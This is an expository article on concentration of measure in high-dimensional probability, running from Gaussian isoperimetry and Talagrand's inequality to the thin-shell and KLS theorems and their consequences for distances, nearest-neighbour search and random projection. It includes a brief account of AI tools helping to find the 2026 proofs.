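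For Gaussians, the isoperimetric inequality is exactly equivalent to a statement about Lipschitz functions. The Tel Aviv University notes state that for every 1-Lipschitz function f of a standard Gaussian point X in any dimension, there is a 1-Lipschitz function g of one variable such that f(X) and g(X₁) have the same distribution. To derive this from the isoperimetric inequality, suppose for simplicity that f(X) takes no single value with positive probability, and let g(z) be the value that f(X) stays below with probability Φ(z). Enlarging the set where f ≤ g(z) by ε gives a set of probability at least Φ(z + ε), on which f is at most g(z) + ε. So g(z + ε) ≤ g(z) + ε, which makes g 1-Lipschitz.

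Conversely, the theorem implies the isoperimetric inequality. For the distance from a closed set A of probability p, the matching g can be taken as increasing. It is zero up to z = Φ⁻¹(p) and rises no faster than z after that, so it is below ε for every z below Φ⁻¹(p) + ε. The points less than ε from A therefore have probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε), which is the isoperimetric inequality. Informally, a 1-Lipschitz function of a million Gaussian coordinates is no more spread out than a single coordinate.

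### Independent coordinates and the choice of distance

Concentration does not depend on the Gaussian's symmetry. Latała's *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures* describes a proof of Gaussian isoperimetry by Sergey Bobkov that uses coin tosses. Bobkov rewrote the isoperimetric inequality as one about functions, in a form that holds for a product of two distributions whenever it holds for each of them. He proved it for one fair coin, so it holds for any number of independent coins. Suitably scaled sums of coin tosses approach the bell curve, so the inequality also holds for one Gaussian coordinate, and therefore for any number of independent ones.

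For independent coordinates of any kind, the simplest distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two lists differ. McDiarmid's inequality is the standard result in this setting. Suppose that the coordinates of X are independent and that changing the i-th coordinate alone never changes f by more than c_i. Then

P(f(X) − E f(X) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + c_d²))

The coordinates need not be numbers. The proof uses the expected value of f given the first i coordinates, as i goes from 0 to d. Revealing the i-th coordinate changes this expected value by an amount that lies in a range of width at most c_i, which contributes a factor of at most e^(u²c_i²/8) to the bound on E[e^(u(f − E f))]. The product of the d factors is at most e^(u²(c_1² + … + c_d²)/8), and Markov's inequality with the best u then gives the result.

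The inequality applies to a classifier's error rate measured on 10,000 test images, as with CIFAR-10. Suppose the images are independent draws and nobody used them to build the classifier. Replacing one image changes the measured error rate by at most 1/10,000, so every c_i is 0.0001. The probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by two percentage points or more is then at most 2e^(−8), or about 0.07%.

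Ledoux gives the version for sets, α(r) ≤ e^(−r²/(2d)) in Hamming distance. If a set contains half of all possible strings of 3,072 coin tosses, changing fewer than 170 tosses, about 5.5% of them, is enough to bring 99% of strings into the set.

If we write each toss as 0 or 1, two of these strings that differ in k places are √k apart in Euclidean distance. Let A be the set of strings with at most d/2 ones. For d = 3,072, the number of ones has a standard deviation of about 28. A string with 28 more ones than d/2 needs 28 changes to enter A, so its Euclidean distance from A is √28, or 5.3. For d = 150,528, the standard deviation is 194 and the distance is 13.9. The Euclidean distance to A is a 1-Lipschitz function on these strings, and its spread grows like the fourth root of d. A dimension-free bound like the Gaussian one therefore fails for these strings, which are the corners of a cube.

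Concentration also holds for the solid cube. A coordinate uniform between 0 and 1 has the same distribution as Φ(G), where G is a standard normal variable and Φ is its distribution function, whose slope is at most 1/√(2π), about 0.4. A 1-Lipschitz function of d independent uniform coordinates is therefore a 1/√(2π)-Lipschitz function of d independent Gaussian ones, so by Gaussian concentration it exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most e^(−πt²).

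For the corners, Talagrand found a different remedy, which was to restrict the functions to convex ones. A function is convex if its value at the midpoint between two points never exceeds the average of its values at the two points. If X has independent coordinates between 0 and 1, with any distributions, and f is convex and 1-Lipschitz with median M, then

P(f(X) ≥ M + t) ≤ 2e^(−t²/4)

The distance to A is not convex, because A consists of isolated corners, but the distance to its convex hull, which fills in all the points between them, is convex. The string with 28 ones too many is only 0.7 from the hull, because lowering each of its ones by a little less than 0.02 reaches it. In 150,528 dimensions, the string with 194 ones too many is also 0.7 away.

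This bound follows from a stronger theorem about sets, which Talagrand proved in 1995 in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*. In the theorem, each position in a list has a weight, the squares of the weights add up to 1, and the distance between two lists is the total weight of the positions where they differ. If the weights are fixed in advance and a set has probability 1/2, the points at distance r or more from the set have total probability at most e^(−r²/2). Talagrand instead chose, for each point, the weights that put it farthest from the set, and the bound weakens only to 2e^(−r²/4). For lists of numbers between 0 and 1, this worst-case distance is at least the Euclidean distance to the set's convex hull, which gives the result for convex functions.

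### Thin shells without concentration

The norm is a 1-Lipschitz function, so if every 1-Lipschitz function of a random point is nearly constant, the norm is too. The converse is false. On the sphere of radius √d, take the two caps of points within 60 degrees of the north and south poles. Toss a fair coin to choose a cap, then draw a point uniformly from it. The norm is always exactly √d, so the shell has zero thickness, but the height along the polar axis is 1-Lipschitz and is at least √d/2 in one cap and at most −√d/2 in the other.

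The distance from the random point to the northern cap is zero half the time. Otherwise it is at least √d, or about 55 for d = 3,072, because the edges of the two caps are 60 degrees apart. The northern cap has probability 1/2, and enlarging it by 3, or even by 50, adds no probability. So α(ε) stays at 1/2 until ε reaches √d.

This is consistent with Lévy's inequality, which concerns the uniform distribution on the whole sphere. For d = 3,072 the two caps together cover less than 10^(−191) of the surface. Lévy's inequality explains why two regions so far apart must be so small, but a distribution can still put all its mass there.

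The two caps can be told apart by one coordinate, the height along the axis through the poles, which is near √d/2 or −√d/2 and has a variance of about d/4. In an example from Klartag, no direction has such a large variance. A regular simplex, the generalisation of the triangle and the tetrahedron, has d + 1 corners in d dimensions. Place them at distance √d from the origin and pick one at random. The norm is constant, and the distribution is isotropic, meaning that it has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, with no correlations. Klartag uses the example to show that its projections onto most lines are close to a bell curve. But any two corners are √(2d + 2) apart, about 78 for d = 3,072, so the distance from the random corner to a chosen half of the corners is either 0 or about 78.

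A distribution can therefore match the Gaussian in its norm, covariances and most one-dimensional projections without concentrating. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) proved in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* that this cannot happen for isotropic log-concave distributions, whose densities have a concave logarithm.

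## Which distributions concentrate and which do not

The coordinates of a standard Gaussian are independent and have equal variance, which is rarely true of real data. Without these properties, a Gaussian can fail to concentrate in a thin shell.

### Correlated Gaussians and effective dimension

Let X be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Rotating the axes suitably makes the coordinates independent, with variances λ₁, …, λ_d, which are the eigenvalues of Σ. Rotation leaves the norm alone, so

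‖X‖² = λ₁g₁² + … + λ_d g_d²

where the g's are independent standard normal numbers. Each squared g has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared norm therefore has mean λ₁ + … + λ_d = tr Σ and variance 2(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) = 2 tr Σ². Its standard deviation as a share of its mean is

√(2 tr Σ²) / tr Σ = √(2/d_eff), where d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr Σ²

The effective dimension d_eff equals d when all the variances are equal and falls to 1 when a single direction has all the variance. The table shows cases between these extremes for d = 3,072.

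| How the directions share the variance | Effective dimension | Relative spread of ‖X‖² |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3,072 | 2.6% |
| One direction has 10%, the rest share equally | 97 | 14% |
| The i-th direction has variance proportional to 1/i | 45 | 21% |
| Ten directions share 90% | 12 | 40% |
| One direction has half | 4 | 71% |

If one direction has a tenth of the variance, the effective dimension d_eff falls from 3,072 to 97. With the total variance still at 3,072, the norm is then about 55 ± 4 instead of 55 ± 0.7. If one direction has half the variance, the points no longer lie in a thin shell. The other 3,071 directions still contribute a nearly fixed amount, so the norm is never much below 39, but it exceeds 86 for one point in twenty. In general, if a direction has a share s of the variance, d_eff is at most 1/s², however many other directions there are.

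Effective dimension differs from intrinsic dimension, which counts the coordinates needed to describe the data locally. Points along a curve that winds through many directions have intrinsic dimension 1 but can have a large effective dimension.

For Lipschitz functions in general, the concentration bound depends on the largest variance λ_max. X is a standard Gaussian point stretched by at most √λ_max, so a 1-Lipschitz function of X stays within 3.04·√λ_max of its mean with probability at least 99%. In the last row of the table this range is ±119, but two random points are typically less than 80 apart, so the bound is uninformative there.

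### Log-concave distributions

Results for non-Gaussian distributions need some other condition, and convexity has turned out to be the right one. A distribution is log-concave if its density has the form e^(−V) with V convex. Examples include Gaussians, uniform distributions on convex bodies, and distributions with independent exponential coordinates. Log-concavity allows the coordinates to depend on one another in complicated ways, but it rules out two separate peaks and forces the tails to fall at least exponentially fast.

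The main tool is the Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function by its average squared slope:

Var f(X) ≤ C · E‖∇f(X)‖²

The smallest C that works for every f is the Poincaré constant of the distribution. Power (2026), in *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes*, interprets it using a particle that drifts towards higher density while random noise pushes it about. The influence of the particle's starting point fades at a rate of 1/C, so a large constant means that the particle gets stuck somewhere.

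If V curves upwards by at least ρ in every direction, the distribution satisfies a stronger inequality, with the same constant as a Gaussian of variance 1/ρ, and every Lipschitz function has Gaussian tails. This result doesn't cover uniform distributions on convex bodies, because their V is flat, and the question stayed open for them for decades.

The thin-shell conjecture, in the form that Bobkov and Koldobsky gave it, was that for every isotropic log-concave X in any dimension

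Var(‖X‖²) ≤ C·d

with one constant C for all of them. Since (‖X‖ − √d)² is never more than (‖X‖² − d)²/d, this keeps the average squared distance from the sphere of radius √d below C. Researchers wanted the bound because it implies that most one-dimensional projections of a convex body look Gaussian. For nearly twenty years their estimates of Var(‖X‖²)/d still grew with the dimension. The early ones grew like d^(2/5), later ones like powers of log d, and the last, by Guan, like log log d. Klartag and Lehec removed the remaining growth in July 2025. Their proof pairs up random points from differently tilted versions of the distribution, where tilting means multiplying the density by e^(z·x) for some vector z and rescaling.

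A year later Chen and Klartag (2026), in *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality*, found the best constant, which is 8. Independent exponential coordinates, shifted to mean zero, attain it exactly. Such a coordinate has variance 1 and fourth moment 9, so its square has variance 9 − 1 = 8, against 2 for a normal coordinate. The worst log-concave shell is therefore about twice as wide as the Gaussian one, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 instead of 0.7 for large d. Among uniform distributions on convex bodies the worst case is the solid regular simplex, where the constant is just under 4. (Klartag's example of a distribution that fails to concentrate used only the corners of the simplex, which are not a convex set.)

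The core of the proof starts by writing X as the gradient of a convex function ψ at a random point with density e^(−ψ). Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of ψ at that point. The mean of H is the identity. Let N be the mean of the sum of the squared entries of H, and let D measure how fast H changes in a curved geometry that H defines. The Poincaré constant in that geometry is 1, so N − d ≤ D. Differentiating the equation that links ψ to the density of X gives N ≥ 2D. Together these give N ≥ 2(N − d), so N ≤ 2d. An older inequality then gives Var(‖X‖²) ≤ 4N ≤ 8d.

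Letwin (2026), in *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)*, extended the argument to every quadratic function of X. Bizeul and colleagues note that this covers log-concave distributions with unequal variances. If Y has mean zero and covariance Σ, then Var(‖Y‖²) ≤ 8 tr Σ². The relative spread of ‖Y‖² is then at most √(8/d_eff), twice the Gaussian value, so a large effective dimension guarantees a thin shell for every log-concave distribution.

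### The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits theorem

The thin shell concerns one function, the norm. In 1995 Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits, who were studying random walks inside convex bodies, made a conjecture that covers all Lipschitz functions. Quanta Magazine's *Statistics Postdoc Tames Decades-Old Geometry Problem* (2021) illustrates it with the problem of cutting an apple without dimples into two equal portions with the smallest possible cut. A dumbbell can be divided by a small cut through its neck, and although a convex body has no neck, it was far from obvious that one in thousands of dimensions had no similarly small cut. Under the conjecture, no cut, however curved, is smaller than the best flat cut by more than a constant factor, which is the same in every dimension.

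The conjecture (KLS for short) has two other forms, equivalent up to the values of the constants. One is that all isotropic log-concave distributions share a single bound on their Poincaré constants. The other is that every 1-Lipschitz function f of such a point satisfies

P(|f(X) − E f(X)| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−ct)

with the same c > 0 in all dimensions. Several groups proved the conjecture in October 2026. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, give an explicit value, C ≤ 25, which they did not fully optimise.

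The thin shell follows in two lines. The gradient of ‖x‖² is 2x, and E‖X‖² = d, so

Var(‖X‖²) ≤ C · E‖2X‖² = 4C·d

With C = 25 this bound is 100d, so Chen and Klartag's direct bound is much sharper for the norm, but KLS applies to every function.

The step from the Poincaré inequality to exponential tails takes a little longer. Let f be 1-Lipschitz with mean zero, and write M(u) for E[e^(u·f(X))]. The function e^(uf/2) has a gradient of length at most (u/2)·e^(uf/2), so the Poincaré inequality gives

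M(u) − M(u/2)² ≤ (Cu²/4) · M(u)

which rearranges to M(u) ≤ M(u/2)² / (1 − Cu²/4). The same inequality bounds M(u/2) in terms of M(u/4), and so on. What is left over tends to 1, because f has mean zero, and at u = 1/√C the factors multiply to about 1.72. By Markov's inequality,

P(f(X) ≥ t) ≤ 1.72 · e^(−t/√C)

With C = 25, any 1-Lipschitz function of any isotropic log-concave point lies within 30 of its mean with probability at least 99%, compared with 3.04 for a Gaussian point. A range of 30 is a weak guarantee in 3,072 dimensions, where two random points are about 78 apart, but a strong one in 150,528 dimensions, where they are about 549 apart.

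The same bound, applied to the distance f from a set of probability p, limits the mean of f. Since f is zero on the set, it is below its mean by the entire value of the mean with probability at least p, so the mean is at most √C · ln(1.72/p). For a set of probability 1%, this limit is 26. By comparison, a Gaussian point is almost always within 5 of such a set.

Better constants would narrow the gap, but no bound that holds for the whole class can decay faster than exponentially. An exponential coordinate, shifted to mean zero, is a 1-Lipschitz function of the point, and it exceeds t with probability e^(−t−1).

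### How the proof came about

Most of the progress since 2013 has come from stochastic localization, which Ronen Eldan introduced that year. The technique multiplies the density by a random Gaussian factor that sharpens over time, chosen so that the average over all random outcomes is always the original density. After time t the reweighted density has curvature at least t, so any cut through it must be large, and averaging gives a bound on cuts through the original distribution. The process has to stop before the covariance of the reweighted density grows too large. *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025) gives a short proof with a stopping time of about 1/(log d)², which leaves a factor of log d in the bound on cuts.

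In July 2026 Letwin used the new thin-shell estimates to lower the bound on the Poincaré constant to order √(log d). On 1 October Song and Zhang posted the first version of *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant* (2026), which gave a bound of order 16^(log* d), where log* d is the number of times the logarithm must be applied to d to reach 1 or less. It is 3 for d = 3,072 and 4 for d = 10^80, so the bound is constant for practical purposes, but it does not prove the conjecture. Bizeul and colleagues used a criterion from this version to complete the proof. According to *Convexity, the spectrum of free Laplacians and geometric consequences* (2026), Song and Zhang then also completed the argument in a second version dated 4 October. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan worked concurrently by a different route.

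Song and Zhang's criterion bounds the Poincaré constant by looking at how the average of a function f changes as the distribution tilts by a small vector z. If, for every f whose square averages 1, the k-th coefficient of the Taylor series of this average in z is at most R^k for every k, then the Poincaré constant is at most a fixed multiple of R².

A dumbbell-shaped distribution, which has a bottleneck, shows why this test is sensible. Let f be +1 on one lump and −1 on the other. If the lumps are far apart, a slight tilt moves most of the probability from one to the other, and the average of f changes abruptly. Isotropy alone keeps the first coefficient below 1. The second coefficient would be large if the distribution mixed points from two shells of different radius, but the thin-shell theorem rules that out. The rest of the proof has to control the coefficients of every higher order.

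Bizeul and colleagues do this first for linear functions, whose coefficients are the cumulants of the distribution (the mean, the covariance, the third moments about the mean, and so on). Stochastic localization links each cumulant to the next, so the bound on the third from the thin-shell work gives bounds on all the higher ones. *A note on slicing* (2026) notes that the proofs share these higher-cumulant bounds.

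A trick called suspension covers the remaining functions. It takes N independent copies of X, evaluates f on each, and adds one new coordinate equal to the sum of the N values divided by √N, plus a little noise. If N is large, f bends the density so slightly at each copy that the joint distribution, in N·d + 1 dimensions, is still log-concave. The new coordinate, which stands in for f, is a linear function of this larger log-concave point, so the bound for linear functions applies to it. This works only because the cumulant bounds do not depend on the dimension.

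AI systems did much of this work. Bizeul and colleagues write that ChatGPT found most of the proofs and ideas in their paper. They suggested suspension themselves, and otherwise saw their job as understanding the proofs and explaining them better. They remark in their introduction that, given the earlier progress, the conjecture "poses little challenge for contemporary AI tools". Chen and Klartag report that GPT-5.6 Pro produced the initial proof of the sharp thin-shell bound after Chen pointed it to an earlier paper by Klartag and suggested which quantity to bound.

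Other groups describe a more even division of labour. Letwin credits ChatGPT with writing the technical appendix and with pointing out a special case of the key estimate, which Letwin then saw how to generalise. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proposed the overall strategy and used several models to develop the individual steps. In September, *A dimension-free bound for the isoperimetric constant of unconditional log-concave measures* (Mikulincer and Zadik, 2026) had settled the case of distributions that stay the same when any coordinate changes sign. Mikulincer and Zadik credit the core ideas to AI tools, with which they exchanged messages over several weeks.

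### Where concentration fails

Heavy tails break concentration even when the coordinates are independent. If each coordinate has variance 1 but exceeds x in absolute value with a probability that falls only like 1/x³, the fourth moment is infinite. The shell is still thin relative to its radius, but its width grows like d^(1/6). The largest coordinate, which is a 1-Lipschitz function, grows like d^(1/3) and fluctuates by a similar amount. With Cauchy coordinates, whose tails fall like 1/x, there is no thin shell. A few enormous coordinates dominate the norm, and in any high dimension its 90th percentile is about 13 times its 10th.

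A shared random factor does as much damage with no heavy tails in sight. Multiply a standard Gaussian point G by an independent positive number S whose square averages 1. The coordinates of SG remain uncorrelated with variance 1, but

Var(‖SG‖²) = d²·Var(S²) + 2d·E[S⁴]

and the first term takes over as d grows. The norm is about S√d, so its relative spread is that of S, in any dimension. If S varies by 10%, the norm is 55 ± 5.5 for d = 3,072 and 388 ± 39 for d = 150,528, against ±0.7 for the plain Gaussian. This is nearly invisible in any single coordinate, whose fourth moment rises only from 3 to about 3.12.

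One cannot detect this variation from the covariance matrix either. The matrix is the identity, so the formula for d_eff gives 3,072, but the norm varies, relative to its mean, as much as that of a Gaussian in about 50 dimensions. The formula is reliable for Gaussians, and up to the factor of two for log-concave distributions, but in general one has to measure the norms. The sharp thin-shell bound implies that a mixture like this cannot be log-concave once d exceeds about 150.

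When a distribution has separated clusters, its norm can still concentrate while other Lipschitz functions do not, as with the two polar caps on the sphere. An equal mixture of two standard Gaussians with centres 2a apart is log-concave exactly when a ≤ 1. At a = 5 its largest variance in any direction is 26, and a log-concave distribution with the same covariance would have a Poincaré constant of at most 25 × 26 = 650. The mixture's constant grows roughly like e^(a²/2) and is about 100,000 at a = 5, so Power's particle would almost never cross from one cluster to the other.

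Even a small gap in a distribution's support can rule out dimension-free concentration. A fair coin toss has no finite Poincaré constant, because a function can take different values at +1 and −1 and have zero slope at both. This is why the corners of a cube lack the dimension-free concentration that the Gaussian has.

### Photographs and learned representations

The distribution of photographs is not log-concave. Log-concavity requires the density halfway between two photographs to be at least the geometric mean of their densities. But the point halfway between a photograph of a frog and one of a truck looks like a double exposure, which cameras almost never record. So the KLS theorem does not apply to photographs as a whole, and a single class of them may depart even further from the Gaussian if it occupies an exponentially small share of the volume.

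Natural images also have a low effective dimension. Their average power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, so broad patches of light and dark carry far more variance than fine texture. A Gaussian with this spectrum on a grey 32 by 32 grid has an effective dimension of about 71, out of 1,024. A 224 by 224 grid has 49 times as many pixels, but the effective dimension is only about 180, because it grows with the square of the logarithm of the grid's width. The squared norm would still vary by 17% on the smaller grid and 11% on the larger one.

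These figures leave out overall brightness, which varies between images and lowers the effective dimension further. If brightness accounted for a quarter of the variance, d_eff would be at most 16.

Photographs also have the shared random factor. Doubling a camera's exposure doubles the light recorded at every pixel, and haze reduces all the contrasts in a scene together. Around 2000, Martin Wainwright and Eero Simoncelli modelled the responses of edge-detecting filters to photographs as Gaussian numbers multiplied by a random scale that neighbouring responses share. Subtracting each picture's average brightness and then dividing by its contrast gives all pictures the same norm. This places them on a sphere but does not make them concentrate there.

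The internal representations of neural networks often have a fixed norm by design. Layer normalisation, a standard component of language models, shifts and rescales each vector of d activations to have mean 0 and variance 1 across its coordinates. The vector's norm is then exactly √d until the network applies its learned scales. Because the normalisation produces this thin shell, the shell is not evidence of Gaussian behaviour.

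The last-layer vectors of a classifier can come close to the worst case for concentration. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported that when training continues after a network already labels every training image correctly, the vectors of each class shrink towards their class average, and the averages settle near the corners of a regular simplex. With ten classes of equal size, the vectors have equal variance in nine directions, so their effective dimension is 9 however wide the layer is. For a Gaussian with that effective dimension, the standard deviation of the squared norm would be 47% of its mean. The last-layer vectors all have nearly the same norm, but like the corners in Klartag's example they do not concentrate.

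## Distances, angles and nearest neighbours

In 1,000 dimensions, nearly every point of a standard Gaussian sample lies about 31.6 from the centre. The distances and angles between pairs of points are also nearly constant.

### Two random points

If X and Y are independent standard Gaussian points, each coordinate of X − Y is normal with variance 2, so X − Y has the same distribution as a standard Gaussian point multiplied by √2. By the results for the norm, the distance between X and Y is therefore about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 0.71 × √2 = 1. For d = 1,000 this gives 44.7 ± 1. When Wegner simulated 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, the average distance was 44.65 and the variance 0.89.

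The cosine of the angle between X and Y, seen from the origin, is their inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) divided by the product of their norms. Each product X_iY_i has mean 0 and variance 1, so the inner product has mean 0 and standard deviation √d, while the product of the norms is about d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For d = 1,000 this is 0.032, so the angle has a mean of 90 degrees and a standard deviation of about 1.8 degrees.

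The University of Edinburgh's *Lecture 4* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by rotating the axes until X lies along the first one. The first coordinate of Y is still a single draw from a normal distribution, which is tiny compared with Y's norm of 31.6. The argument works for any fixed vector in place of X, such as the gradient of a classifier's score.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives a formula for the distance between two random points whose coordinates are independent and share a distribution, which need not be Gaussian. If the squared difference in one coordinate has mean μ and variance σ², the distance in d dimensions is about √(dμ), with a standard deviation of about σ/(2√μ). For coordinates uniform between 0 and 1 and d = 1,000, the distance is about 12.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.24.

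Angles depend on where the origin is. If the origin is a corner of the cube, two independent uniform points in high dimensions have a cosine of about 0.75, which is an angle of about 41 degrees. Subtracting the mean brings the angle back to about 90 degrees. Pixel values are never negative, so even two images of pure noise have a high cosine similarity unless they are centred first.

### Many nearly perpendicular directions

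In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be if each angle may differ slightly from 90 degrees. Musco (2020) proves this in the lecture slides *compsci 514*, using random vectors whose entries are +1/√d or −1/√d, each with probability 1/2. Each vector has norm 1. The inner product of two vectors is a sum of d independent terms, and McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds ε in absolute value by 2e^(−ε²d/2). (Musco uses a weaker exponent.) Among t vectors there are fewer than t²/2 pairs. With t = ½e^(ε²d/4), the probability that any pair's inner product exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 1/4, so there is a set of t vectors in which none does.

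| Every angle within | d = 1,000 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 degrees of 90 (ε = 0.1) | 6 | 1,082 | about 10^163 |
| 11.5 degrees of 90 (ε = 0.2) | 11,000 | 1.1 × 10^13 | about 10^653 |
| 17.5 degrees of 90 (ε = 0.3) | 3 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^29 | about 10^1470 |

The number of random vectors depends on ε²d, so when the tolerance is small, exponential growth starts only at large d. In the first row, the d coordinate axes outnumber the vectors from the random construction at both d = 1,000 and d = 3,072. At ε = 0.01, the tolerance in Musco's example, random vectors outnumber the axes only above half a million dimensions.

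### Small samples look like simplices

Studies of gene activity may measure tens of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005), in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*, studied the shape of such samples by fixing the number of points and letting the dimension grow. All distances between points approach the same value, so the points approach the corners of a regular simplex. Nearly all the randomness is in the simplex's orientation.

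They illustrated this with samples of three Gaussian points. Three points always lie in a plane, so one can draw the triangle they form. In two dimensions the triangles varied widely in shape. In 200 dimensions they were close to equilateral, and in 20,000 dimensions, where each side is about 200 long with a standard deviation of 1, the triangles were almost indistinguishable from one another.

The theorem also holds for non-Gaussian data if the coordinates have bounded fourth moments, their average variance converges to a constant σ², and coordinates far apart in the list are almost independent. The distance between two points, divided by √d, then tends to √2·σ as d grows. The last condition is hard to apply to data with no natural order, such as gene measurements, and *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions* (Ahn, Marron and colleagues,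 2007) replaces it with a weaker one. For Gaussian data, the effective dimension determines whether distances concentrate, because X − Y has the same effective dimension as X.

Suppose the points fall into two classes, A and B. Let σ² and τ² be the average variances per coordinate in A and B, and let μ² be the squared difference between the class means, averaged over coordinates. When the dimension d is large, the distance between two points, divided by √d, is close to √2·σ if both are in A, √2·τ if both are in B, and √(σ² + τ² + μ²) if they are in different classes.

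These distances can cause errors in a classifier that gives each new point the label of its nearest neighbour. Suppose classes A and B are both Gaussian with mean zero in 1,000 dimensions, and the standard deviation per coordinate is 1.1 in A and 1 in B. Two points of A are about 49.2 apart, but a point of A is only about 47.0 from a point of B. With 100 examples of each class, nearly every new point of A has its nearest neighbour in B, so the classifier labels almost everything B and is wrong about half the time. The classes can still be told apart, because a threshold on the norm classifies about 98% of the points correctly. Hall and colleagues show that, as d grows, other standard classifiers also end up giving every point the same label when the class means differ in only a fixed number of coordinates.

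### Random projection

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, uses the same concentration to shrink data. For any n points in any number of dimensions, there is a linear map into k dimensions that changes every squared distance between them by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2010) quotes an explicit sufficient size, due to Sanjoy Dasgupta and Anupam Gupta:

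k ≥ 24 ln n / (3ε² − 2ε³)

For 60,000 colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and ε = 0.1, which keeps distances accurate to about 5%, the formula in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives k = 9,431, about a sixteenth of the original 150,528 dimensions. A million pictures would need 11,842. The formula does not depend on the original dimension, so it also gives 9,431 for the 60,000 pictures of CIFAR-10. Those have only 3,072 dimensions, so the lemma with this constant offers no reduction.

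The map multiplies each point by a random matrix with k rows and d columns, whose entries are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/k. For any fixed pair of points, the squared distance after the map, divided by the original squared distance, is distributed like the squared norm of a standard Gaussian point in k dimensions divided by k. This ratio is close to 1 by the thin-shell bounds, and the stated k makes the probability of an error larger than ε at most 2/n² for each pair. Summing over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs leaves a probability of at least 1/n that no pair fails, which proves that a good map exists. For 60,000 points, about a fifth more dimensions raise this lower bound to 99%.

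Garivier and Pilliat (2024), in *On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, show that the same k suffices for any random entries that have variance 1 before scaling and tails no heavier, in a precise sense, than those of a normal distribution. Entries chosen by coin toss therefore work as well as normally distributed ones. No linear map can do much better in general. *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014) uses the coordinate axes and random Gaussian vectors to construct point sets for which any linear map needs a dimension of order (log n)/ε².

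### When the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer

Searching for the nearest neighbour of a query is a standard way to find similar pictures or documents. In 1999 Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, asked when the nearest item is much closer than the others. Their setting is a sequence of problems indexed by m, which usually stands for the dimension. Each has n independent data points, with n fixed, and an independent query. Let D_m be the distance from the query to a random data point. If, for some constant p > 0,

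Var(D_m^p) / (E[D_m^p])² → 0 as m → ∞

then for every ε > 0 the probability that the farthest data point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest tends to 1.

The proof starts by dividing D_m^p by its mean. The quotient has mean 1 and a variance that tends to zero, so it converges to 1. With n fixed, the smallest and largest of n such quotients also converge to 1, and so does their ratio. The proof does not use the geometry of the space, and D_m need not be a proper distance.

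For standard Gaussian data in d dimensions, the variance of the distance between two points is about 1/(2d) of the squared mean distance, so distances become more alike, relative to their mean, as d grows. Among a million points in 1,000 dimensions, the nearest to a typical query is about 41 away and the farthest about 49. A slight error in the query can then change which point is nearest.

The coordinates need not be independent. Beyer and colleagues list cases that satisfy the condition although every coordinate is correlated with every other, and one in which the i-th coordinate has variance 1/i. Convergence can be slow, though. In that last case, distances still vary by about 10% at d = 3,072 because the effective dimension is low.

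The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, so they simulated a million uniform points. The farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension, roughly 10 times as far in 10 dimensions, and 4 times as far in 20. They also criticised the database research of the time for testing search methods on such data without comparing them with a plain scan of every item, which was often faster from 10 dimensions up.

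### Clusters and intrinsic dimension

Beyer and colleagues identified the main exception to their own theorem. If the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one, the points in that cluster are much nearer to the query than all the others. The right answer to a nearest-neighbour search is then the whole cluster, since distances within it may be nearly equal. If the query falls outside every cluster, the theorem applies to the choice of nearest cluster.

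Distances between points can distinguish two clusters even when their centres are closer together than typical points of the same cluster. If two standard Gaussian clusters in 1,000 dimensions have centres 20 apart, points of the same cluster are about 44.7 apart and points of different clusters about √(2,000 + 400), or 49.0, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases. In general, the squared distance between the centres has to exceed the random variation in the squared distance between points, which is of order √d, so the centres must be more than some multiple of d^(1/4) apart.

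The condition also fails when the data have few degrees of freedom. Beyer and colleagues generated points on a tilted plane in up to 100 dimensions, and the ratio of farthest to nearest distance stayed as large as for ordinary two-dimensional data.

One can define a data set as having intrinsic dimension m if the number of other points within a small distance r of a typical point grows like r^m. Doubling r doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. If n points are spread evenly over an m-dimensional ball of radius R around a query point, the nearest is therefore at a distance of about R·n^(−1/m). With 60,000 points, this distance is 3% of R for m = 3, 58% for m = 20 and 99% for m = 1,000.

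Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned the counting rule into a widely used estimator in 2005. Let T_j be the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour. If counts grow like r^m, the logarithm of T_k/T_j, averaged over j from 1 to k − 1, is about 1/m. So one computes

m̂ = (k − 1) / [ln(T_k/T_1) + … + ln(T_k/T_(k−1))]

at each point and averages the results. If the k-th neighbour is typically 5% farther away than the ones before it, the estimate is about 20.

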